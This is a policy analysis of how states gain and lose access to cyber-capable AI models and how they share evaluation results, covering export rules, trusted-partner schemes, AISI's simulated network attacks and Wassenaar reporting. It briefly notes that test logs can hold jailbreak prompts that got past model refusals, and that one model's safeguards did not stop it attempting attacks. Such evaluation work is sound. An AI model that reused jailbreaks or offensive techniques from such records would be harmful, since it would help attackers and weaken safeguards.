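A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November uses another test that companies can apply. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their parent company's, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule covers remote access to chips and servers (BIS, 2026), but it does not set out which foreigners may use a model.

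### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government had once tried to rank countries openly. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies got preferential access to American AI technology, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and everyone else, including India, faced limits on how much computing power they could import. The allies included Australia, Canada, France, Germany and Japan, according to Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models*.

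The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, using a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. It did not control open-weight models or classify remote use of a model as an export.

Industry objected, as did allies placed in the middle group. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed most of the rule only on 19 November 2026, though many accounts treat the 2025 announcement as its end. The control on weights was therefore still formally in effect during the June dispute, but nobody was enforcing it.

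A public ranking insults the countries in the lower groups, but those countries at least know their status. In June 2026, Britain and France learned only after the ban had begun that they had no more right to Mythos 5 than any other country.

### How trusted-partner access works

Anthropic's arrangements show the main parts of a trusted-partner scheme.

The company first chooses whom to admit, then checks whether they can keep the model secure. Glasswing members must meet its security requirements before they get access, because anyone who steals a member's login can use the model too. This check can take a long time when the member is a public body with its own rules, as ENISA found.

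Members don't all need the same model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 already divided users into two tiers by how many safeguards applied to them. Anthropic went further in October by opening the Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. The company had said in June that it wanted the programme to let many more organisations use Mythos-level abilities for specific defensive tasks.

Developers also monitor how customers use their models. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and shut down attacks. This would be a serious drawback for a foreign government. An agency that used the model to find weak points in its own networks would leave a record of them with an American company, possibly long enough for a US court or agency to demand it.

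Finally, a developer can withdraw access from a single account when it sees misuse. The June directive withdrew access from every foreign user at once, including those Anthropic had already vetted.

### Who would do the choosing?

The schemes of 2026 differ mainly in who selects the users.

| Scheme | Who selects | Foreign users | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic, in contact with the US government | Organisations in more than 15 countries | Members moving to the Cyber Verification Program |
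| Commerce Department letter of 26 June | US government | Foreign employees of approved US organisations | Later eased for some foreign institutions, including ENISA |
| OpenAI's restricted access | OpenAI | European Commission and ENISA, among others | ENISA has GPT-6 Astra |
| G7 "trusted partners" | Not settled | Not settled | Discussed at Evian in June |
| India-US corridor | Both governments, with the companies | Indian government, companies and other users | Proposal |

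ENISA already had OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, when it got Mythos 5, according to *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*, an AFP report published by Boursorama. The directive applied only to Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an attempt to label it a supply-chain risk. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. A foreign agency's access could therefore depend on which American company it dealt with and on that company's relations with the administration.

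OpenAI's models may still have been subject to official influence. On 26 June another developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, said it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had told the government who they were.

G7 leaders discussed their "trusted partners" scheme at Evian, in France, on 15–17 June, days after the ban. It could have replaced separate deals with a shared list of cleared countries or organisations, but the scheme had no visible effect on who got Mythos 5. The exemptions of 26 June went to American organisations, and the EU obtained the model through its own negotiations with Anthropic. A meeting at the summit between Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may have mattered more. Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a national security threat, The Next Web reports.

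In May, Chaudhuri proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor" between India and the United States. The two governments and the companies would agree on conditions under which Indian users could lawfully get the most advanced models. He argues that India needs its own arrangement because it isn't an American treaty ally. Treaty allies already have procedures for handling controlled technology, while India has had to struggle for each exception, as it did with jet engines and drones.

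He also thinks India has bargaining power. Microsoft and Google had together invested over $30 billion there in eight months, and India could make it harder for American companies to do business there if they withheld their best models. This gives the companies a reason to lobby Washington, but the commercial risk may matter less to an export official who believes a model is a weapon.

The proposal leaves negotiators to settle the hardest questions, which are what India would have to promise and what would happen if Washington changed its mind. Later events also undercut Chaudhuri's assumption that treaty allies would get access first. India reportedly joined Glasswing's country list two weeks after his essay appeared, without a corridor, and the ban in June treated India and Britain alike.

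### Should defenders rely on access that can vanish?

Differential access means giving defenders a model before everyone else, or giving them a stronger version, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic said in June that the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. If both claims are right, early access is especially valuable to defenders for a short period.

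People outside the programme also benefit. When a Glasswing member fixes a flaw in widely used software, a hospital in Kenya can install the patch without access to the model. But this doesn't protect software that no member has a reason to check, such as a ministry's own tax system. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced cyber tools, but in June it had about 200 partners.

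Critics say the June ban showed how fragile this arrangement is. CEPA, a think tank that works on US-European relations, says the ban hurt the defenders it was supposed to protect. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that states should treat access to these models as part of their national defence, and the possible loss of that access as a security risk. Christakis, a law professor, doubts the more alarming European interpretations, and writes in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. He may be right about the motive, but losing access while responding to an attack would hamper an agency just as much.

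The damage from a sudden cut-off depends on how the defender was using the model. A company that had spent May finding and fixing flaws in its software still had those fixes on 13 June, but one that relied on the model to check each new release or spot intruders had a gap in its defences that evening. This was a real risk for some Glasswing partners, which were using Mythos Preview for checks before release. However, the order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so partners on the older model may have kept access.

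Early access is therefore worth taking even if it might end without warning, especially for clearing a backlog of old flaws. But it is risky to rely on for daily defence unless the user has an alternative.

### Woodward and Rogoyski's remedies

Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, don't think most countries can solve the problem by building their own leading models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for such models, and the cost of keeping up multiplies every year. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that other countries make sure they can keep working when a supplier disappears.

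They advise governments and companies to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, with an open-weight model as a fallback. They also recommend keeping a copy of the weights, having enough computers in the country to run them, and regularly practising the switch. They estimate that a national facility for running models would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. In a presidential memorandum from June, the US government similarly told its own security agencies to draw on several suppliers and keep control of their systems.

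The fallback would be noticeably weaker. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test of 41 known browser flaws, it never ran its own code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have been able to do less with them.

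Plenty of defensive work, such as sorting through logs and reviewing code, doesn't need the strongest model. But Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more specialised chips, which puts it out of reach for the small operators that Meserole worries about. These operators could share a national or regional facility, as Woodward and Rogoyski suggest, if someone built one.

Using suppliers from different countries is also hard, because in practice the only choices are the United States and China. Chaudhuri thinks it would border on reckless for India to run closed Chinese models capable of finding flaws in Indian systems. A country can avoid some of that risk by running open-weight models on its own machines. But the United States has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models, which is one reason to keep a local copy.

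Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate guarantees before the next dispute. They propose that the United States publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies in advance, and make exceptions for them. National cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries would keep their access even if everyone else lost it. Such a guarantee would have helped after 12 June, when the US government had no agreed way to distinguish British defenders from Russian spies.

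They argue that the United States has its own reasons to agree. It deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after stopping in 2000 it kept the power to deny the service. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being an ally. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* likewise argues that buyers will accept an inferior product if they can't count on the American one. French leaders responded to the June ban by calling for faster support for Mistral, a French AI developer.

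The weakness of any guarantee is that the country giving it can break it in an emergency, which is when the other side needs it. Woodward and Rogoyski admit that they are generalising from one case, and they published their paper as a draft, before peer review. In reply to the suggestion that June was a one-off, they argue that governments tend to reuse powers that have worked.

Their remedies also deal mainly with governments that withdraw access. In September AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic didn't provide it, and a promise from Washington not to interfere would not have obliged the company to provide it. Britain would also have needed a contract with Anthropic that covered new versions of the model.

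## Why is it hard for states to share evaluation results?

A government that has tested a model has to decide whom to tell. AISI published its main findings on Mythos Preview in April, which let every other government read them, but US agencies don't have to release anything they learn under the June executive order. An evaluation result can be a single word or thousands of pages of logs, and most of the obstacles to sharing get worse as the result gets more detailed.

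### Secrecy and originator control

US officials use classified benchmarks under the executive order, and the scores will often be classified too, because they may reveal what the benchmarks measure and where the threshold lies. To send a score to the Japanese government, a US official needs approval to release it, a secure channel and a recipient whose clearance the US recognises.

Originator control then bars a state that receives secret information from passing it on without the sender's consent. Suppose the NSA tells AISI that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks. AISI can't tell its French counterpart until Washington agrees, even though France runs the same software. AISI needs separate approval for each further country, and the model may be released before the last approval arrives.

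States follow the rule because they fear losing their supply of intelligence. In 2010 an English court ordered the British government to publish seven paragraphs summarising US intelligence about the treatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed. American officials had warned that publication could make them reconsider what they shared. In 2013 Parliament restricted the courts' power to order such disclosures.

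When evaluation results are secret, the best solution is to write a shareable version at the same time as the secret one. Intelligence agencies already do this with a "tear line". The text below the line leaves out sources and methods, so it can go to more readers. For an AI evaluation, that text might say only that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network without human help. Someone still has to approve the wording, but they can do so once for a whole group of countries.

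Institutes can also use tests that were never secret. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by institutes from eight countries and the EU. The United States didn't take part, but the testers used software that its AI testing centre had written and published.

### What developers allow

A company that gives an institute access to an unreleased model also reveals the model's abilities, the weak points in its safeguards and often its launch date. The company will usually want a say in who else learns these things. Most agreements between developers and institutes are not public, so it is hard to know how strictly they limit sharing.

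The Frontier Model Forum says developers hold information back because they fear penalties from regulators, lawsuits and helping a competitor, and because they are often unsure what the law lets them share. Sending a result abroad can add to each of these worries. For example, the recipient might be the European Commission, which can fine the developer, or the French government, which wants to support Mistral, one of the developer's competitors.

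A government could ease companies' fear of penalties by promising not to base any on the test results they share. Companies would probably share more, but a regulator that learned of a serious danger this way would have to ignore it or break the promise. A company could also disclose bad results early to protect itself from penalties.

It would be simpler for the developer and the institute to agree in their contract, before testing starts, which findings the institute may share, with whom and when. AISI has published specific scores for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so developers evidently tolerate some disclosure.

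States can also share results without naming the model, but this removes most of the value of a warning. Seah and colleagues call the models they tested A to F, so readers can learn how to run a better test but not which product to worry about.

### Results that contain usable flaws

The full record of a cyber test includes the commands the model ran and any exploit it wrote. It may also include the prompts testers used to get past the model's refusals. Anyone who obtains the record can reuse all of this.

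If test questions are published, developers may also train new models on them, either on purpose or by collecting them with other web text. Scores then rise without a matching rise in ability. The Canadian institute therefore recommends "selective disclosure", according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Evaluators would explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold cyber datasets and details of jailbreaks.

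The danger of sharing a log depends heavily on the target. AISI mostly tests models on invented networks with a built-in attack route. Someone reading a log of such an attack may learn useful techniques, but not how to break into any real hospital's network. Anthropic's staff pointed Mythos Preview at real operating systems, and their logs contained zero-days.

Institutes can share more if they test models only on simulated networks and software flaws that vendors have already patched, but these tests are less informative about real-world attacks. In its evaluation of Mythos Preview, AISI warns that its test networks have no active defenders and that the model is not penalised for triggering alarms. The institute plans to add defences and to track how AI performs in attacks on real systems, which will make its results more useful to other governments but harder to share.

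### Zero-days that a state wants to keep

Some governments have reason to keep a software flaw secret, because they can use it for spying, police work or military operations. The US uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a zero-day, a flaw the maker doesn't yet know about. An agency that finds one submits it to a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies. The board weighs the flaw's value for intelligence against how many people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the flaw.

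In May 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted English hospitals. It spread by using a flaw that the NSA had reportedly kept secret for years before a leak exposed it. That November, the White House published its rules for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. The US government says it disclosed 39 flaws under these rules in 2023, but it hasn't published the number it kept secret.

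If an American agency tests a model on real software and finds zero-days, those flaws become candidates for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which a review board decides whether to tell the vendor about a flaw or keep it secret. If the agency sent the full results to an ally, the board would lose control of that decision, because the ally might tell the vendor, use the flaw itself or let it leak. Other intelligence services would learn where to look even from a count of flaws by product.

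Sharing can also delay a patch. Under the VEP rules, agreements with foreign partners may limit what the United States can disclose. If Britain told the United States about a flaw in confidence, American officials might not be free to warn the software's maker.

The NSA's different roles make this worse. It evaluates models under the executive order, helps run the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) and collects foreign intelligence, so a government that sends it a list of software flaws can't be sure that the vendor will hear about them first. Chinese rules raise a similar doubt because they require details of flaws to be reported to a ministry within two days.

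A notification scheme can avoid much of this by leaving out specific flaws. Governments would tell each other what a model can do, while the testers would report each flaw to the maker of the affected software under the usual deadlines. The VEP also has a middle option of telling allied governments about a flaw at a classified level so that they can protect their own systems.

Cyber-capable models may weaken the case for keeping software flaws secret. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. That estimate is probably too low now, because models can search the same code thousands of times. If one state's model finds a flaw today, a rival's may find it next month. An agency that expects this might disclose the flaw, but it might instead hurry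 to use it first.

### Fear of showing a weakness or a lead

When a ministry tests a model by having it attack the ministry's own tax system, the report shows where that system is weak. The ministry has good reason to keep the report from other governments, including friendly ones that might leak it. This problem is fairly easy to avoid, because the ministry can warn others about the model by sharing only its result on a standard test, which reveals nothing about the ministry's networks.

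It is hard to persuade a state to reveal that it is ahead in AI. A rival that learns how capable an American model is may speed up its own work or try to steal the weights. An ally may ask for access, which would be awkward for Washington to refuse.

However, a lead in this field may not last long enough for secrecy to help much. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models perform like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump that came with Mythos Preview, and its longer estimate rests on only a few simulated networks. An intelligence agency may also consider a four-month lead worth protecting.

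### AISI's simulated network attack

Even governments that trust each other completely can mislead each other with test results. AISI's best-known test shows why.

"The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to one part of the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must explore the network, steal passwords, move between machines and reverse-engineer unfamiliar software. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the test, describes an agent with security software, including Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools.

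Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three. In three of ten attempts, the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version had never completed.

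A model's name alone does not identify which version an institute tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that sceptics consider GPT-5.5 about equal to Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 matched the April version of Mythos Preview but had half as many successes as the later version. Two governments could both quote correct figures for "Mythos Preview" and still reach different conclusions about its rivals because they had tested different versions.

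### Why ten attempts aren't enough

Suppose two institutes test the same model, and one reports three successes in ten attempts while the other reports six. Both figures are estimates of an unknown success rate, and a 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain each estimate is. If testers repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples. For a share of successes p in n attempts, its two ends are:

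(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval (z = 1.96), three successes in ten give a range of about 11–60%, and six in ten give about 31–83%. The ranges overlap a great deal.

Suppose the two governments have agreed to warn others about any model that succeeds at least half the time. The institute with six successes would send a warning and the other would not, even though the difference between their results might be due to chance. If the model's true success rate were 45%, two institutes making ten attempts each would get results on opposite sides of the threshold about half the time.

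More attempts would allow more precise estimates of a model's success rate. Thirty successes in 100 attempts would give a range of about 22–40%, and 60 would give about 50–69%. A full run of The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500. Newer models may cost more, but most governments could afford the test if they had access to the model.

Chance alone could explain the difference between AISI's own results of three and six, but the newer version's success with Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

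### Compute, tools and safeguards

More attempts don't help if the institutes set up their tests differently. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and evaluators usually stop a test after a fixed number of them, which limits how long the model can work on the problem.

The number of tokens a model is allowed to use can reverse an evaluation's result. None of the models in AISI's *More compute, more capability* could complete the attack in The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An institute that stopped its tests at 10 million tokens would have reported that no model could carry out the attack.

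AISI found the same effect on shorter tasks. With 2.5 million tokens each, the strongest models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks of about 14 hours. Newer models gain the most from a larger budget, so tests with a low limit underestimate these models the most, and they are the ones governments are most worried about.

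An institute can have good reasons to set a low token limit. AISI caps one series of tests at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without a limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. But a foreign official who sees only the score may think it shows the most the model can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That difference could decide whether a government treats the model as dangerous.

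Advice on token budgets has also gone out of date quickly. In 2025, Seah and colleagues doubled the budget from 2.5 million to five million tokens and gained almost nothing, because the two models they tested had stopped improving before one million. Later, AISI and the security company Irregular found that models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. An institute that had copied the settings from the joint exercise would have underestimated these newer models.

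Tools matter in less predictable ways. Seah and colleagues removed one of the tools their models used to run commands. Success rates fell slightly, and the models often worked around the missing tool, for example by running system commands from inside a Python program. But they used far more tokens. On one set of tasks, removing the Python tool multiplied one model's token use by 13 and the other's by 120. If the token limit is tight, a missing tool could therefore cause a failure that looks like a lack of skill.

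Some failures were due to faults in the test setup rather than limited hacking ability. An automated scan of the test logs suggested that models tried to open a missing, damaged or unsuitable file in about half the runs. It also flagged problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest tasks. The scan may have made mistakes, but an institute that fixed such faults could report a higher score for the same model than one that didn't.

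Results also depend on whether a model's safeguards were on during testing. Testers ask a closed model's developer to switch off the filters and refusals if they want to measure the most the model can do, and leave them on if they want to measure what an ordinary customer can do with it. Both tests are reasonable, but their results may differ widely. For an open-weight model, the result without safeguards matters more, because users can often remove them.

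Governments can run different tests and still deal with these problems, but they need to state the exact model version, the number of attempts, the token limit, the tools and whether the safeguards were on. AISI also recommends testing at several token limits and reporting how the score rises. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, the recipient knows the model can probably do more.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

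Britain and the United States published their joint evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026. Its developer, Moonshot, had released the model a week earlier and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Other governments therefore had about four days to read the findings before anyone could download a permanent copy of the model.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the two main exercises the testers used. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit, with the last stage being to run the attacker's own code on the target. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, while the strongest closed models reached it for about 20 flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with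 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the leading open-weight model in June.

The other exercise was The Last Ones, with ten attempts and up to 100 million tokens for each.

| Model | Complete attacks in ten attempts | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | Not stated |
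| GLM-5.2 | Not stated | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 |
| Strongest US models in the July comparison | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3's single success is weak evidence about its exact success rate, since the Wilson interval runs from about 2% to 40%. The ExploitBench result is stronger evidence, because the difference between 0 and 20 out of 41 is too large to be due to chance, but it covers only one piece of software. The agencies warn that their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than their estimates for other models because it comes from that benchmark alone.

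With the American models' safeguards switched on, the gap might have been smaller. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The agencies ran only some of their usual tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, but they did not explain the problem. They may have been concerned that a company running a model on its own servers could see the test questions. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so other institutes can now run the model on their own machines.

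Sharing worked in this case. Two governments agreed on a method and a text within a week, and everyone else could use the result. Woodward and Rogoyski rely on that result in their advice to countries without advanced models of their own.

The joint report was also close to the easiest case for sharing results. Moonshot had already released the model to the public, so the agencies didn't need to protect an unreleased product. ExploitBench uses known flaws, and The Last Ones is an invented network, so the results revealed no zero-days. The main finding, that a Chinese model trailed American ones, gave Washington little reason for embarrassment. An equally quick joint report on an unreleased American model would be much stronger evidence that allies can share results when doing so is difficult.

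### The international network of AI institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China are not members. The members set up the network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They changed the name after a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

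The network has published three joint tests. The United States, Britain and Singapore led the first, a pilot in 2024. The second, from June 2025, compared how models behave in different languages. The third, a month later, tested AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

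For the cyber part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office each tested two open models on 40 professional-level hacking puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench and 79 mostly easier tasks from another, InterCode. Each institute started with ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens and the same basic tools, then changed one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results.

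In the basic version of one comparison, the models solved about 68% and 57% of the InterCode tasks but only 11% and 8% of the Cybench tasks. The choice of benchmark affected the scores more than anything else the institutes varied. Two governments using different benchmarks could therefore give the same model very different scores, even if they agreed on every other setting.

One model's results also varied between attempts at the same task, with both successes and failures on more than half of the InterCode tasks. Uncertainty about its average score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Five attempts may be enough for an average over 79 tasks, but not for a single long exercise such as The Last Ones.

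Seah and colleagues say that the aim was to improve testing methods and that the models' abilities were a secondary concern. The network has shown that institutes can share tools, settings and analysis, but not yet that ten members can pass on an urgent warning about an unreleased model.

States that take part in a test also don't always have an equal role. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published record of all three tests and found that the institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud and translated material into Kiswahili, but the paper found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model. Canada is a wealthy country, so money alone doesn't explain the pattern. Either country may have chosen its role, and the reports may have left out some of its work.

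A government that can't run a test itself has to trust the results of a government that did. Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the model, responsibility for leading part of the test, and the right to publish separately. This would make errors easier to catch, but it would be hard to arrange for an unreleased closed model because information could leak from each additional institute. With open-weight models, the main costs are computers and staff.

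In 2026, members met again in Seoul as they completed their first guidance on good testing. It covers how to choose a benchmark, get the best performance from a model, keep logs and make results comparable. The guidance is mainly for independent evaluators, but governments could adopt it for the results they send each other.

### Graded disclosure

Governments can share a verdict, a score, a method or the full record of an evaluation, depending on what the recipient needs.

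| Level | Example from the April test of Mythos Preview | Use to the recipient | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | It can attack a small, weakly defended network once it has access | Warning network operators | The recipient can't check it |
| Score | Three complete attacks in ten attempts, with 100 million tokens each | Comparing it with other models | Rivals learn how large the lead is |
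| Method | The network design, tools and settings | Repeating the test | Developers can train for it |
| Full record | Every prompt, command and exploit | Checking for errors and studying the attack | Attackers could reuse the contents |

According to AISI, the network's French institute suggests that evaluators first ask which decision a result will inform, and for whom. The same question can help states decide what to share. A health ministry deciding whether to update its software sooner may need only a verdict, while another AI institute needs at least the score and settings to judge whether the verdict is sound.

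A verdict on a model means little if the state sharing it keeps the threshold secret. If the United States told Japan that a model was a "covered frontier model", Japanese officials would know that the NSA was concerned, but not what the model could do. A negative verdict can be more misleading than a positive one, because a model that fails to complete an attack may only have run out of tokens. Even the shortest verdict should therefore come with the model version, number of attempts, token limit, tools and state of the safeguards, which would be of little use to an attacker.

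Sending the evaluation method is especially useful for open-weight models, because the recipient can download the model, repeat the test and reach its own conclusion. For a closed model, the recipient would also need access from the developer.

The full record should go to very few people. A government could let foreign specialists read it in a secure room without taking a copy. It could also publish a hash of the record alongside the verdict, as Anthropic does for flaws it can't yet discuss. The hash would keep the government from changing the record after an attack without being noticed, though it wouldn't prove that the test was any good.

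The right amount to share also changes over time. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (Thurnherr, 2025) stresses that institutes need to keep monitoring the factors behind their sharing decisions. A launch date is a commercial secret only until the launch, and an exploit becomes less dangerous once most users have installed the patch. Governments and developers could agree on a timetable before testing begins. Other governments might get the verdict before launch, the score on launch day, and the attack logs after users have had time to update their software.

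## What do export-control regimes show?

Since 1996, some governments have shared sensitive information about dual-use technology, by set deadlines, through export-control regimes. These are groups of supplier states that agree on which goods are dangerous enough to need a licence. In 2013 one regime tried to control hacking tools, but its wording alarmed the people who fix software flaws, and the regime spent four years correcting it.

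### How a regime works

Members of an export-control regime agree on a common list of goods, software and technology. Each state writes the list into its own law, and its own officials decide whether to license an export. When they refuse, they tell the other members, so that a buyer turned away in Germany can't place the same order in Japan without officials there knowing of the refusal. Members change the list by consensus, so any member can block a new entry.

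A regime has no inspectors and no court. If a member approves a reckless sale, the others can complain, but they can't reverse it.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The Cold War export-control regime was stricter. The United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to keep military and advanced industrial technology from the Soviet bloc. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could veto the sale.

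The veto worked only when members knew what a company was selling. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. It had described them to Japanese officials as a simpler model. Governments that rely on AI developers to describe their own models could be misled in a similar way.

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. Its 17 members had concluded that controls aimed at the East were no longer suitable after the Cold War, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015). They negotiated a successor in the Dutch town of Wassenaar and brought Russia into the talks in 1995. In July 1996, 33 states approved the founding document.

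Under the new arrangement, each state alone decides whether to approve an export, and members can no longer veto each other's sales. They still need consensus for joint decisions, including changes to the list and the admission of new members. Russia, for example, can block the addition of a laser to the list, even though it can't prevent Germany from selling that laser.

The Wassenaar Arrangement now has 42 members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, India and most EU countries, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). China is not a member.

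### What Wassenaar members must report

The list has a basic tier and two higher tiers, "sensitive" and "very sensitive". The reporting rules for dual-use items depend on the tier.

| What happened | Items | Form of the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member refused a licence | Sensitive and very sensitive | Each case | Preferably 30 days, at most 60 |
| A member refused a licence | Basic tier | Totals | Twice a year |
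| A member issued a licence or made a transfer | Sensitive and very sensitive | Totals | Twice a year |
| A member approved a deal that another had refused in the past three years | Sensitive and very sensitive | Each case | Preferably 30 days, at most 60 |

The reports cover exports to non-members. When members refuse an export in the higher tiers, they should name the item, quantity, buyer, any agents, final user, stated purpose and reason for refusing. They must keep the information they receive confidential. Members also report deliveries of major weapons every six months.

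The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996), as amended up to 2002, sets the same deadlines of 30 and 60 days as the 2014 text.

These deadlines would be too slow for cyber-capable models. Suppose such models had been on the sensitive list, and the United States had refused an export licence for Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, the day of its directive to Anthropic. Other members might not have heard about the refusal until 11 August, about six weeks after the public abroad regained access to the model. If the refused buyer had been British or French, the rules would not have required the United States to report the refusal, because both countries are members.

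The content of the reports would be more useful than their timing. From a refusal notice, other governments learn who tried to buy something and why an official was suspicious. For AI, they could learn that a front company had sought a model with its safeguards removed. However, developers make most decisions about who gets these models, so a government could report a refusal only if it had made the decision itself or heard about it from the developer.

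Wassenaar also has a broader, voluntary exchange in which members can raise anything they consider relevant. One suggested topic is "projects of concern" in non-member states, including their level of technology, stage of development and future plans. A warning about a Chinese laboratory's unreleased model would fit this topic. But Russia is a member, so a Western government would probably send that warning through another channel.

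### Consulting before selling what another state refused

A member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can approve a sale that another member has refused and tell the others up to 60 days later. Under the "no-undercut" rules of three other regimes, members are expected to consult the state that refused an export before they decide on a request for an essentially identical one.

| Regime | Subject | After another member's refusal | Russia a member? | China a member? |
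|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use technology | Report an approval afterwards | Yes | No |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear goods and related technology | Consult first | Yes | Yes |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, drones and their parts | Consult first | Yes | No |
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological items | Consult first | No | No |

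When one state has refused an export, another state that consults it can still approve the sale, but it will know why the first state refused. EU law makes this consultation mandatory before a member state approves a dual-use export that another member state has recently refused.

The rule works only if governments can tell when two exports are essentially the same. The Australia Group has a workable test for equipment, which checks whether the specifications are the same or similar and the buyer is the same. AI models are harder to compare. GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview got the same result on AISI's simulated network attack, but they may not be equivalent for other kinds of attack. A rule based on the buyer would be easier to apply. If one government refused a company access to any restricted cyber model, the others would consult before giving that company access to one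 of theirs.

The Australia Group also leaves out refusals under national "catch-all" powers, which let officials block exports of an unlisted product because of who might use it or how. The US letter to Anthropic in June rested partly on such a power. If AI rules copied this exclusion, refusals like that one would not trigger consultation.

### The control on intrusion software

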